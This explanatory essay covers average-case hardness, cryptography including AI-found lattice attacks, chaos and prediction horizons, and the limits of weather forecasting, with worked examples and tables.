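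Statistical methods predict how long a solver will take better than theory does. In the 2000s Lin Xu, Frank Hutter, Holger Hoos and Kevin Leyton-Brown built SATzilla, a program that measures dozens of features of a formula, estimates how long each of several solvers would take, and runs the one that looks fastest. It won several medals in the SAT Competition. But its estimates are based on formulas that solvers have already attempted, so they are reliable mainly for similar formulas. The usual way to find out whether a solver can handle an unfamiliar problem is still to run the solver.

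## Which problems stay hard in practice?

Large random problems and problems designed to be hard, such as breaking a cipher, seem to stay hard in practice. Random problems lack the regularities that solvers exploit in chip designs and logistics plans, and cipher designers try to leave none that an attacker could use. But nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard for every efficient algorithm, and even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show this.

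### Five possible worlds

A problem is hard on average if every efficient algorithm fails on a substantial share of instances drawn from a stated distribution. Complexity theorists usually require that a computer can draw instances from the distribution quickly, because otherwise hard instances might exist that no one could produce.

Impagliazzo's *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995) describes five worlds, each consistent with everything proved by then. It illustrates them with a contest between the young Carl Friedrich Gauss and a vengeful schoolteacher, Grouse, who wants to humiliate Gauss with a problem that Gauss can't solve. Grouse must be able to show the class a correct answer afterwards, so the problem's solutions must be easy to check.

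| World | What is true there | How Grouse fares |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | Gauss solves whatever Grouse can check |
| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average | Grouse needs a very long time to find a hard problem |
| Pessiland | Hard instances are easy to produce, but not together with their solutions | Gauss is stumped, and so is Grouse |
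| Minicrypt | People can produce hard instances with known solutions, but cannot agree on a secret in public | Grouse wins |
| Cryptomania | Strangers can agree on a secret over a public channel | Grouse wins, and can let every pupil except Gauss in on the answer |

In Heuristica, P differs from NP but few people would notice. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that takes Gauss more than a day, and a year to find one that takes more than a month. Impagliazzo points out that the hardness could still matter if each solution leads to the next problem and solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up. If the first problem takes an hour to think up, it takes two hours to solve. Three hours have then gone into reaching the second problem, so it takes six hours to solve. The third takes 18 hours, and the tenth takes more than four years.

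P ≠ NP rules out only Algorithmica, and only if we ignore randomised algorithms. Encryption between people who already share a key requires at least Minicrypt, and a secure connection to an unfamiliar website requires Cryptomania. Most cryptographers work as if we live in Cryptomania, but nobody has proved that this follows from P ≠ NP.

Even assuming that P ≠ NP, nobody has ruled out Heuristica. In *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) study the same question for the polynomial hierarchy, a larger family of problems that includes deciding whether some smaller circuit gives the same output as a given one on every input. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2021 that if every problem in this family is easy on average, then algorithms can solve them all in time 2^O(n/log n) even in the worst case. This running time is only slightly better than exponential,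 and a full answer would need polynomial time. Goldberg and colleagues identify the missing step and prove that relativisation, an obstacle to proving P ≠ NP, is an obstacle here too.

### Random 3-SAT

Random 3-SAT is the standard test case for average-case hardness. Each clause of a random formula contains three of the n variables, chosen at random, and each variable is negated with probability 1/2. The difficulty of solving the formula then depends mainly on the ratio of clauses to variables.

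Almost every large formula has a solution when there are few clauses per variable, and almost none does when there are many. The change happens near 4.27 clauses per variable, a number physicists calculated in the early 2000s with methods developed for disordered magnets. Rigorous proofs from the same decade place the change between 3.52 and 4.49. Ehud Friedgut proved in 1999 that it becomes abrupt as the number of variables grows.

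Counting solutions shows roughly where the change happens. Each clause excludes one-eighth of the assignments, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has 2ⁿ × (7/8)^m solutions on average. This average falls below 1 when there are more than about 5.19 clauses per variable, so above that ratio most large formulas have no solution. The true threshold is lower because a few formulas with very many solutions raise the average. With 100 variables and 427 clauses, the average is about 200,000 solutions, although roughly half of the formulas have none.

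Formulas near the threshold are also the hardest for solvers. David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque measured this in 1992 by running a simple branching program on small random formulas. The running time rose steeply towards a peak at about 4.3 clauses per variable and then fell. Below the peak, formulas have many solutions, so the program finds one easily. Well above it, a few guesses usually produce a contradiction, so the program can abandon each branch early. At the peak, it often has to go deep into a branch before finding that the branch contains no solution.

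The problem gets easier after the peak but remains hard. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that resolution, the form of reasoning behind CDCL solvers, needs exponentially many steps to refute most large random formulas, even with many clauses per variable. Near the peak, programs that must determine whether each formula is satisfiable can typically handle only several hundred variables, far fewer than many industrial formulas contain.

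Finding a solution is much easier than proving that there is none. Survey propagation, a method that came out of the physicists' work, found solutions to random 3-SAT formulas with a million variables and about 4.2 clauses per variable. So the difficult range is quite narrow for programs that only look for solutions.

### The overlap gap property

The overlap gap property partly explains why so many different algorithms fail on random problems. The overlap of two solutions is the fraction of variables on which they agree. A random problem has the property if any two good solutions either agree on nearly every variable or differ on many, with no pairs in between. David Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan used such a gap in 2013 to prove limits on algorithms.

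The argument applies to stable algorithms, meaning those whose output changes only a little when the input changes a little. In outline:

1. Run the algorithm on a random formula and record its solution.
2. Replace the formula's clauses one at a time with new random ones, and run the algorithm again after each replacement, until nothing of the original formula is left.
3. The last solution has nothing to do with the first, so the two differ on a large share of the variables.
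4. Each replacement changed the output only slightly, so at some point the output was at a medium distance from the first solution.
5. If no solution of any formula along the way lies at that distance, the output at that point was not a solution. The algorithm therefore can't succeed reliably.

This requires a somewhat stronger gap, which covers solutions of different formulas along the path as well as solutions of a single formula. The argument doesn't assume that P ≠ NP, as arguments from NP-hardness do, but it rules out only certain families of algorithms.

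For various random problems, researchers have used overlap gaps to rule out broad families of algorithms. These include some methods that imitate a cooling physical system, circuits and quantum algorithms with few layers, and local algorithms, which set each variable based only on its neighbourhood. They also include low-degree polynomials, which can imitate many of the message-passing methods that physicists and statisticians use.

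Results for random k-SAT show how much the overlap gap explains. For large k, random formulas have solutions up to about 2^k × ln 2 clauses per variable, but the best polynomial-time algorithm, which Amin Coja-Oghlan published in 2010, is proven to work only up to about 2^k × (ln k)/k. This leaves a wide range in which solutions exist but no known efficient method finds them. Guy Bresler and Brice Huang proved in 2021 that low-degree polynomials fail above about 4.9 times Coja-Oghlan's limit. Their theorem doesn't cover k = 3, and it concerns finding solutions rather than proving that none exist, so the overlap gap is only a plausible explanation for random 3-SAT.

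Some problems with an overlap gap are still easy to solve. Suppose each clause states whether the number of true variables among three is odd or even. Random problems of this sort can have an overlap gap, yet the elimination method from algebra courses solves them in about n³ steps. Elimination isn't stable, because changing one clause can change the whole solution. In 2024, Shuangping Li and Tselil Schramm proved that a less artificial problem, finding the shortest path between two points, has an overlap gap in certain random graphs, although it is among the easiest problems in computer science. They also showed that low-degree polynomials can solve it, so an overlap gap alone does not rule out even that family of algorithms.

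An overlap gap therefore suggests that a problem is hard, but a clever algorithm may still exist. If a small fraction of the clauses in the odd-or-even example are wrong and nobody knows which, elimination spreads the errors through the whole calculation, and no efficient method is known. Cryptographers design systems that rely on this kind of difficulty.

### Hard problems with known answers

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. More exactly, given the output for a randomly chosen input, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding any input that produces it. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate. A computer multiplies two 125-digit primes in well under a millisecond, but factoring a 250-digit product of two such primes in 2020 took about 2,700 years of processor time.

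In Minicrypt, Grouse wins by picking a secret x, computing f(x) for a one-way function f, and asking Gauss for any input with that output. If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved the converse.

It is difficult to produce a hard problem together with its answer. Suppose someone picks an assignment, then generates random 3-SAT clauses and discards those the assignment violates. Each remaining clause has seven equally likely patterns of agreement with the hidden assignment, and any given literal agrees in four of them. So if a variable appears 200 times, a majority vote over its appearances reveals its hidden value about 98% of the time. There are better ways to hide an assignment, but in Pessiland none of them would produce hard problems.

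Ciphers for people who share a key only need to scramble messages thoroughly. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, compares their design to driving a tractor into quicksand and burying it under cement. In July 2026 an Anthropic model improved an attack on a seven-round version of AES, the most widely used of these ciphers. The real cipher has at least ten rounds of scrambling. The attack also requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice, which would take more than a quadrillion years at a billion messages a second.

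Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely, needs problems with some mathematical structure, because the owner of the secret key has to be able to undo what everyone else finds hard. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* points out that people know only a handful of suitable problems, and that too few researchers have studied them for anyone to be sure that no better attacks exist.

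### Learning with errors

Encryption that relies on factoring being hard won't be safe if someone builds a large quantum computer, because Peter Shor found a fast quantum algorithm for factoring in 1994. Many replacements rely instead on a problem called learning with errors, which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. *NoMod* (2025) describes it informally as solving a noisy system of linear equations.

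Here is a toy version with two secret numbers, x = 20 and y = 31. All arithmetic wraps around at 97, as on a clock with 97 hours. An attacker sees these equations:

- 2x + 3y = 36
- 5x + 7y = 26

Five times the first equation minus twice the second gives y = 128, which wraps around to 31. If a small error in each equation changes the right-hand sides to 37 and 25, the same calculation gives y = 135, which wraps around to 38. A single step has turned two errors of size one into an error of seven. With hundreds of unknowns, the errors would grow until they covered the whole clock, and the result would reveal nothing about the secret.

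The attacker's problem is equivalent to finding the point in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, that is nearest to a given location. This is easy in two dimensions but seems very hard in several hundred.

Regev also proved that an efficient method for solving random instances of learning with errors would give an efficient quantum method for solving even the hardest instances of certain lattice problems. No such link between random and worst-case instances is known for NP-hard problems in general. The lattice problems in Regev's proof are probably not NP-hard, so it doesn't base cryptography on P ≠ NP.

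A general system of equations needs a large table of coefficients. To save space, NIST, the US standards agency, uses structured lattices in its standards. In these lattices, shifting a row of numbers and changing signs produces many other rows. In the smallest version of ML-KEM, the main standard for agreeing on keys, 1,024 numbers replace 262,144. Browsers and messaging apps already use ML-KEM.

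### What Anthropic's models found

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published lattice results that its unreleased Claude models had produced. The most prominent is a quantum algorithm that solves some structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), gives the running time as n^O(log n), where n is the size of each structured block and the number of blocks is fixed. CIRG is a panel of 21 cryptographers, according to Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026). Anthropic had shared drafts with several of the panel's members two weeks before publishing the results.

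This changes how security grows with size. If an attack takes exponential time, doubling n squares the attacker's work, for example from 2^128 steps to 2^256. If it takes n^(log₂ n) steps, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the work only from 2^64 steps to 2^81.

At the key sizes used in practice, the attack's running time depends heavily on the hidden constant in the exponent. For ML-KEM, which uses n = 256, a constant of 1 would give 2^64 steps, while a constant of 16 would give 2^1024. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest standard key sizes. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are already impractical. The new attack also needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has.

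Anthropic told the reviewers that it had found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Other papers in the release strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices, and CIRG counts all this as meaningful evidence in their favour. CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices, based on OpenAI's refutation of ETH, that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time.

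NIST (2026) responded that it remains confident in its standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster. Aaronson (2026) is more worried. In *Now It Can Be Told*, written just before the papers came out, he argued that the structured problems can no longer count as hard for quantum computers, and that bad constants often improve. Both positions seem reasonable, since NIST is discussing current key sizes and Aaronson the assumption behind them. CIRG also expects the attack to improve, but leaves open whether the improvements will reduce the resources needed to break real systems.

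### What insight can do against designed hardness

The lattice results suggest that insight helps most where designers left structure that can be exploited. The new algorithm depends on the algebra that makes the standards compact. *On the Concrete Hardness Gap Between MLWE and LWE* (Ogilvie, 2026) had already shown that symmetries in structured lattices give attackers an advantage at realistic sizes, although standard security estimates treat the structure as harmless.

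HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that also uses structured lattices, was weakened more. In 2026, an Anthropic researcher working with an AI model developed an attack that roughly halves HAWK's security in bits. A scheme meant to take 2^128 steps to break would then take about 2^64, though the attack's running time is still exponential. The attack combined known techniques and needed no new mathematics. Doubling the key size would restore the security but make HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction.

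A more capable reasoner can sometimes solve a problem that experts designed to be hard. The designers can respond with longer keys or less structured problems, and for now this adds much less work for them than for the attacker. Aaronson recalls asking in 2022, when NIST chose its standards, why people didn't just accept larger keys in return for a less structured problem.

The evidence for unstructured lattices is encouraging but hard to weigh, because outsiders can't tell how thorough a failed attack was unless the attackers report their effort. CIRG has asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems they failed to break, and how much effort they spent on each.

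### When an opponent chooses the instance

An opponent who can choose the instance can choose a hard one, unless we live in Algorithmica or Heuristica. The argument that real problems have structure that makes them easier is therefore weakest when there is an opponent. A delivery company's routes depend on where its customers are, and nobody chose those locations to make routing hard. But someone encrypting a message picks a random key so that an attacker will have no pattern to exploit.

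The amount of computation required also favours the side that sets the problem. If the best attack is to try every key, the user can cancel a millionfold increase in the attacker's computing power by lengthening a 128-bit key to 148 bits, which adds very little to the user's work.

The one-time pad, an old cipher, is secure without relying on computational hardness. Its key is a random string as long as the message and is used only once. Every possible message of that length fits the encrypted text equally well, so no amount of intelligence or computing power can recover the right one. But the two sides must first share a secret key that long, so most people rely on computational hardness instead.

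Most opponents have less freedom than a cipher designer. A rival firm has to sell something and an army has to move supplies, which limits how unpredictable or intricate their plans can be. Designers of public-key ciphers are also restricted, because the owner of the secret key must be able to solve the problem. So the advantage of choosing the problem instance is greatest for tasks such as keeping a secret, where the problem has no purpose except to be hard.

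Attackers usually bypass encryption by exploiting faulty software, stealing passwords or deceiving the people who hold the keys. AI had not publicly broken any widely used modern encryption by 28 November 2026 (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *AI's assault on the impossible*), but AI-assisted break-ins by other means were already common. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) advises users of the lattice standards to change nothing for now, because a mistake during a hurried change is a greater risk to their data than the new attack. Nobody designed software faults to be hard to find, so the hardness of a cipher is a poor guide to how well a more capable attacker would do against the system around it.

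## Why does chaos limit how far ahead anyone can predict?

Chaos limits prediction because errors in the starting data grow exponentially, so each time a forecast is extended by a fixed amount, the measurements must become more precise by a constant factor.

### Lorenz's restart and the 1963 model

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered this by accident in 1959. *The Saltzman–Lorenz Exchange in 1961* (Lewis and Lakshmivarahan, 2024) traces the discovery to a weather model with 12 variables, which came before the famous 1963 model that people often link to the story. Lorenz wanted a closer look at part of a run, so he stopped the computer, typed in a line of numbers from an earlier printout and started it again. In an example from the American Physical Society, the computer's memory held .506127, but the printout showed only .506. The new run drifted away from the old one, and after about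 two simulated months they had nothing in common. Lorenz later recalled that the difference doubled roughly every four simulated days. At that rate, an error of 0.000127 grows to about 1 in 52 days, or 13 doublings, which is consistent with the two months in the account.

When Lorenz described the result at a symposium in Tokyo in 1960, some of the leading forecasters doubted that it would carry over to more complicated models. Lorenz went looking for a simpler and more convincing example, and found one in a colleague's equations for a layer of fluid heated from below. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, reduced them to three variables. X is the strength of the circulation, Y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and Z measures how far the temperature departs from a steady change with height:

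- dX/dt = −10X + 10Y
- dY/dt = 28X − Y − XZ
- dZ/dt = XY − (8/3)Z

These equations contain no randomness, and their values stay within bounds. Yet the simulated fluid reverses direction at irregular intervals and never settles into a pattern.

Lorenz noticed that each peak in Z almost exactly determines the next one, and replaced this relation with a simpler rule for numbers between 0 and 1. The rule replaces a number below one half with its double, and a number above one half with double its distance from 1. Each step doubles the gap between two nearby numbers (unless they fall on opposite sides of one half), so an error ε becomes 2ᵏε after k steps. Chaos needs both this stretching and the folding back that keeps the numbers between 0 and 1. Money in a savings account also grows exponentially, but nothing folds it back, so a 1% error in the opening balance is still a 1% error decades later.

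Quanta Magazine (2025) describes error growth as uncertainty spreading leftward through the digits of a number, from the tenths place to the tens place. Under Lorenz's doubling rule, the error doubles at each step, so one more binary digit becomes unknown.

### The prediction horizon

The Lyapunov exponent λ is the average exponential rate at which two nearby trajectories separate. If they start a distance δ₀ apart, the gap δ(t) after time t is roughly δ₀e^(λt), as long as the gap stays small. Formally, λ is the long-run value of (1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ₀) for a vanishingly small δ₀. For Lorenz's doubling rule, e^λ = 2, so λ is ln 2, about 0.69 per step.

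The prediction horizon T is the time after which the error exceeds some tolerance Δ. Setting δ₀e^(λT) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is the time an error takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Because the prediction horizon depends on the logarithm of the measurement's precision, measuring a thousand times as precisely extends it by ln 1000, or about 6.9, Lyapunov times, however precise the original measurement was.

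The logistic map, a simple model of a fluctuating population, can be worked through on a calculator. If one year's population is x, as a fraction of the maximum, the next year's is 4x(1 − x), and λ is again ln 2. Starting from 0.3, the next four values are 0.840, 0.538, 0.994 and 0.022. Starting from 0.301, they are still close, at 0.842, 0.533, 0.996 and 0.018. But after eight steps the values are 0.448 and 0.719, too far apart for the forecast to be useful. The table repeats the comparison with smaller errors and a tolerance of 0.1.

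| Error in the starting value | Horizon from the formula | First step with an error above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.6 steps | 7 |
| 0.000001 | 16.6 steps | 18 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 26.6 steps | 28 |
| 10⁻¹² | 36.5 steps | 37 |

The formula is off by a step or so because λ is an average and errors grow unevenly. Each thousandfold improvement adds about ten steps. The first more than doubles the horizon, but the last extends it by only about a third.

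The logistic map even has an exact solution. The value after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ), where sin²θ is the starting value. This formula gives the value at step 1,000 directly, but it multiplies any error in θ by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the answer is worthless unless the starting value is correct to about 300 digits. A chaotic process can therefore have a shortcut, but finding it doesn't let anyone predict further ahead.

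### Three sources of error

Forecasts go wrong because of errors in the measurements, the arithmetic and the model. Chaos amplifies all three kinds of error, but mathematical skill can reduce some much more than others.

Arithmetic errors are the easiest to fix. Computers usually keep about 16 digits, and the logistic map loses a digit of accuracy every 3.3 steps, so an ordinary calculation has no accurate digits left after about 50 steps. Keeping 400 digits is enough for 1,000 steps, and a laptop can do that calculation almost instantly.

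Two simulations of the solar system that differ only in rounding lose all resemblance to each other within about 100 million years, according to *Mean-element Parareal* (Hippke, 2026). The paper introduces a method for splitting such a simulation among processors, which covers five billion years in 52 minutes on 64 cores, compared with 5.8 hours on one. This speedup does not extend how far ahead the simulation can predict.

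Skill can also reduce model errors when the known laws already imply the missing effect. Laskar (2012), in *Is the Solar System stable?*, gives an 18th-century example. Jupiter seemed to be speeding up and Saturn slowing down, and astronomers wondered whether Newton's law of gravity could explain it. Leonhard Euler won two prizes for work on the question but got the wrong answer. Pierre-Simon Laplace at first suspected comets. In the 1780s he showed mathematically that Newton's law was enough to explain the drift, which was part of a slow oscillation lasting about 900 years. The oscillation arises because five orbits of Jupiter take almost as long as two of Saturn.

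Other model errors can be corrected only with new observations. Most long simulations, for example, treat the solar system as isolated. Kaib and Raymond (2025), in *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future*, ran thousands of simulations that included passing stars and found that the stars raise the odds of Mercury's orbit becoming unstable within five billion years by 50–80%. Astronomers can calculate what a given passing star would do, but they need observations to find out which stars are coming, and the paths of those stars are also uncertain.

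Measurement error is the source of error that better mathematics reduces least. Averaging 100 independent measurements cuts the random error tenfold, which extends the prediction horizon by 2.3 Lyapunov times, but extending it by another 2.3 would take 10,000 measurements in total. A reasoner with perfect mathematics and unlimited computing power would therefore still be limited by the horizon formula, with the initial error δ₀ set by its instruments.

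### How many bounces of a pinball?

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) uses the horizon formula to argue for a hard limit on what any intelligence can predict. Three round disks of radius R = 2 cm stand in a triangle, at least L = 5 cm apart, and a ball bounces between them without friction. Suppose two paths approach a disk in parallel, a tiny distance d apart. They strike the curved surface at places where its angle differs by at least d/R, so after reflection their directions differ by at least 2d/R. By the time the ball reaches the next disk, the paths are at least 2Ld/R apart, or five times the original distance. Repeating this growth from a starting error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the width of an atom, gives the 12-bounce limit in the first section.

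The arithmetic is right, and several of the assumptions make prediction easier than it would really be. Heninger takes the ball's velocity as exactly known and the disks as perfect circles, and fivefold growth is a minimum, because an off-centre hit spreads the paths further. But Heninger seems to be wrong that quantum mechanics forbids fixing the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle says that the more precisely an object's position is fixed, the less precisely its velocity can be, and the trade-off is milder for heavier objects. For a steel pinball, which weighs about 80 grams, fixing the position to within an atom's width need not make the velocity uncertain by more than 10⁻²³ metres per second, which is far too little to matter here.

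Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, work out which compromise between the two uncertainties gives the smallest error for colliding balls. For billiard balls, that error is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, two million times smaller than an atom. They then count how many collisions it takes for quantum uncertainty to grow large enough to determine which ball gets hit next.

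| System | Collisions before quantum uncertainty dominates |
|---|---|
| Air molecules | fewer than 1 |
| Billiards | 8 |
| Bumper cars | 25 |

Billiard balls reach the limit quickly because in this calculation they travel a metre between collisions, which multiplies the error about seventyfold each time. For a ball moving at one metre per second on Heninger's table, the same method gives a limit of about 20 bounces. An atom-sized error limits prediction to 12 bounces, so the quantum limit for an ideal table is about eight bounces further. In a real machine, heat makes the surfaces vibrate, which probably lowers the limit.

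The correction hardly affects the argument, since measuring millions of times more precisely than an atom's width lets us predict so few extra bounces. Whether unpredictability also limits a player's skill is a separate question. LessWrong commenters on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* largely accepted the mathematics but pointed out that good players score by keeping the ball out of the chaotic part of the table.

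### Is the limit one of principle?

Classical physics sets no lower limit on measurement error. Anyone who wants to predict ten more steps of the logistic map can in principle measure its starting value a thousand times as precisely, and can repeat this indefinitely. The prediction horizon therefore grows slowly but without limit, and an intellect with perfect data, like the one Laplace imagined, could predict the whole future.

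Quantum mechanics sets a minimum for δ₀ and therefore a maximum for T. Heninger argues that a fully quantum calculation can't get around this. The ball's wave function, which gives the probability of finding it in each place, starts as a narrow packet and spreads at the same rate as the classical error. Once it covers the table, the theory gives only probabilities for where the ball is.

Physicists disagree about what those odds mean. On the standard view, the outcome is not determined in advance. On the many-worlds view, every outcome happens in some branch of reality. In the theory of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm, particles have definite positions that determine the outcome, but nobody can learn them more precisely than the uncertainty principle allows. In all three cases, a forecaster can predict only the odds, so the limit seems to be one of principle unless quantum mechanics is wrong.

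Albrecht and Phillips go further and argue that all everyday randomness is quantum in origin. In their example of a coin toss, the timing of human nerve signals varies by about a millisecond, which is enough to change the coin's motion by half a turn. They trace this variation to the jostling of molecules in water. They call this a plausibility argument, and it applies only to predictions made before the hand moves. Prediction is much easier once a high-speed camera has recorded the coin leaving the hand. In general, a forecaster who can keep taking new measurements needs each forecast to stay accurate only until the next measurement.

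### The solar system

The planets' orbits are chaotic too, but on a much longer timescale than pinball. Laskar showed this in 1989 using equations that follow the slow changes in the shape and tilt of the orbits rather than the planets' motion around them. The equations had 153,824 terms, but the computer could advance them 500 years at a time. He found that the Lyapunov time for the inner planets was about five million years. By Laskar's figures, an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position grows to about 150 metres in 10 million years, and to 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, in 100 million years.

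Astronomers can therefore calculate the planets' positions accurately for tens of millions of years, but not for much more than 100 million. Even measuring the Earth's position as precisely as quantum mechanics permits would, on a rough estimate, extend that limit only to between 300 and 400 million years, and the unmodelled pull of asteroids and passing stars would make the forecast inaccurate long before then.

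Beyond the horizon, researchers run many simulations and count the outcomes. In 2009 Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau simulated 2,501 versions of the solar system over five billion years. *Dynamic stability of the Solar System* (2015) reports that neighbouring versions started with Mercury orbits that differed in size by only 0.38 millimetres, so the whole set spanned less than a metre. In about 1% of them, Mercury's orbit became so elongated that the planet could hit Venus or fall into the Sun. Further runs showed that Venus and the Earth could also collide.

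Nobody can tell which of these futures will happen. *Reduced solar quadrupole moment compensates for lack of asteroids* (2025) notes that a difference of a few centimetres in Mercury's starting position can determine whether the system stays stable or ejects Mercury, and that no simple mechanism shows in advance which starting positions lead to ejection.

The odds are much easier to estimate than the trajectory. *Simple physics and integrators accurately reproduce Mercury instability statistics* (2022) reports that 2,750 more simulations with simpler physics reproduced the earlier odds. Model error can still affect the odds, as the result about passing stars shows. But an error in the odds does not double every few million years, so better models can keep improving these forecasts far past the point where a single trajectory is informative.

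### Long horizons and systems without chaos

Chaos is a problem for a planner only if the plan depends on predictions beyond the horizon. Over a century, chaos increases an error in the Earth's position by about 0.002%, so it doesn't matter to anyone timing an eclipse or launching a spacecraft. The table shows how much further ahead a thousandfold better measurement allows us to predict in different systems. The figure for the double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, uses an error growth rate that Troy Shinbrot and colleagues measured in 1992.

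| System | Lyapunov time | Added by measuring 1,000 times as precisely |
|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | 0.13 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| Heninger's pinball table | 0.6 bounces | 4.3 bounces |
| Lorenz's 1963 model | about 1.6 circuits of the fluid | about 11 circuits |
| Inner planets | 5 million years | 35 million years |
| Pluto | 20 million years | 140 million years |

Chaos theory does not determine where a given system lies on this scale, so researchers have to measure how fast errors grow in each case. In 1963, Lorenz concluded that exact forecasts of the distant weather were impossible, but that the limit might be "a few days or a few centuries" away.

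Many systems are not chaotic. If a single planet circled the Sun, an error in the size of its orbit would cause an error in its predicted position that grew only in proportion to time. In Hippke's figures for Mercury, an error of one part in 100 million becomes an error of about 0.0004 radians, or some 23,000 kilometres, after 986 years. Without chaos, an orbit known a thousand times as precisely would take a thousand times as long to go equally wrong. Better measurement therefore multiplies the prediction horizon, unlike in pinball. The outer planets come close to this, and Laskar describes the motion of Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune as very regular.

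In other systems, errors shrink. Someone who doesn't know whether a cup of coffee started at 70 or 90 degrees can still predict that it will be at room temperature tomorrow. Even Lorenz's equations behave like this when the heating is weaker. The 28 in the second equation represents the strength of the heating, and if it is 10 instead, the fluid settles into a steady circulation from almost any starting point.

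Engineers routinely rely on systems in which errors shrink. A computer chip, for instance, restores each signal to a clean 0 or 1 at every step, so small disturbances in voltage die out before they can accumulate. This is why a machine built from billions of noisy parts can run for years and do exactly what its program implies. A planner who can choose how to reach a goal can therefore often choose a predictable method, but has no such choice about the weather or other people's decisions.

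### What the Navier–Stokes theorem changes

In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-made solution to one of the most famous problems about fluids. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treating it as continuous rather than as separate molecules. Weather forecasters use versions of them. Since the 1930s, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without bound in a finite time, called a singularity.

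OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that a singularity can form in a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth outside force, while its total energy stays finite. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches long and thin, shrinking as it speeds up. About 10,000 AI agents worked together to produce the proof in 88 hours, and the proof checker Lean has verified it. The theorem settles the two versions of the official problem that allow an outside force, but not whether a singularity can form without one.

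Neither answer to the question would have lengthened forecasts, because the prediction horizon depends on how fast two nearby solutions move apart, while smoothness concerns a single solution with exact starting data. Solutions of Lorenz's 1963 model stay smooth and bounded forever, yet the model is chaotic. Two-dimensional fluid flows can also be chaotic, although mathematicians proved decades ago that they stay smooth.

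The singularity gives little reason to expect worse forecasts, even though the equations stop describing a possible fluid at the moment it forms. It needs a carefully arranged force, and real fluids consist of molecules, so the continuous description fails before any speed becomes infinite. Weather models also divide the air into cells kilometres across, far too coarse to represent a vortex shrinking to a point. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* concludes that such results have no immediate practical consequences. The AI system solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for about 90 years, but extending an accurate weather forecast by a day still requires better observations or a better model.

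## How close are weather forecasts to their limit?

Forecasts of daily weather in the midlatitudes, between the tropics and the polar regions, are useful for about ten days, and most estimates put the limit at two to three weeks. Weather is the best-measured test of the argument from chaos, because forecasters have checked their predictions against the actual weather every day for decades. AI has recently moved some forecasts closer to the limit. One experiment with an AI model suggests that the usual estimates of the limit are wrong, but that evidence looks weak.

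### Why the horizon may be finite

Under the horizon formula from the previous section, measuring a thousand times as precisely always extends the forecast by the same amount of time. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, argued that the atmosphere is less predictable than this formula implies. Air moves in eddies of every size, from gusts in a street to storm systems thousands of kilometres wide. Errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large ones, and then spread to the large ones. Each improvement in measuring small eddies therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before, and the total gain is finite. Lorenz proposed that no observer could distinguish such a fluid from one governed partly by chance, even though it is deterministic.

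A short calculation by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2017) shows when the total is finite. It assumes that an error spreads from eddies of one size to eddies twice as large in roughly the time t that the smaller eddies take to turn over. If k is the number of eddies that fit into a given length, and E(k) is the wind energy at that size, then t is proportional to k^(−3/2) × E(k)^(−1/2). If E(k) is proportional to k^(−p), halving the eddy size doubles k and so multiplies t by 2^(−(3−p)/2).

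Lorenz emphasised turbulence with p = 5/3, for which each halving multiplies t by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. Suppose, for illustration, that errors take five days to spread from eddies 2,000 km wide to eddies 4,000 km wide. Even if the errors start in infinitely small eddies, they reach the 4,000 km eddies after

5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days.

| Size of the eddies where errors start | Days gained by the last halving | Days until errors reach 4,000 km |
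|---|---|---|
| 2,000 km | | 5.0 |
| 1,000 km | 3.1 | 8.1 |
| 500 km | 2.0 | 10.1 |
| 250 km | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| 125 km | 0.8 | 12.2 |
| 2 km | 0.05 | 13.4 |
| infinitely small | | 13.5 |

Perfect knowledge of everything smaller than 2 km would extend forecasts by only about two hours. Each halving of the distance between weather stations takes four times as many stations.

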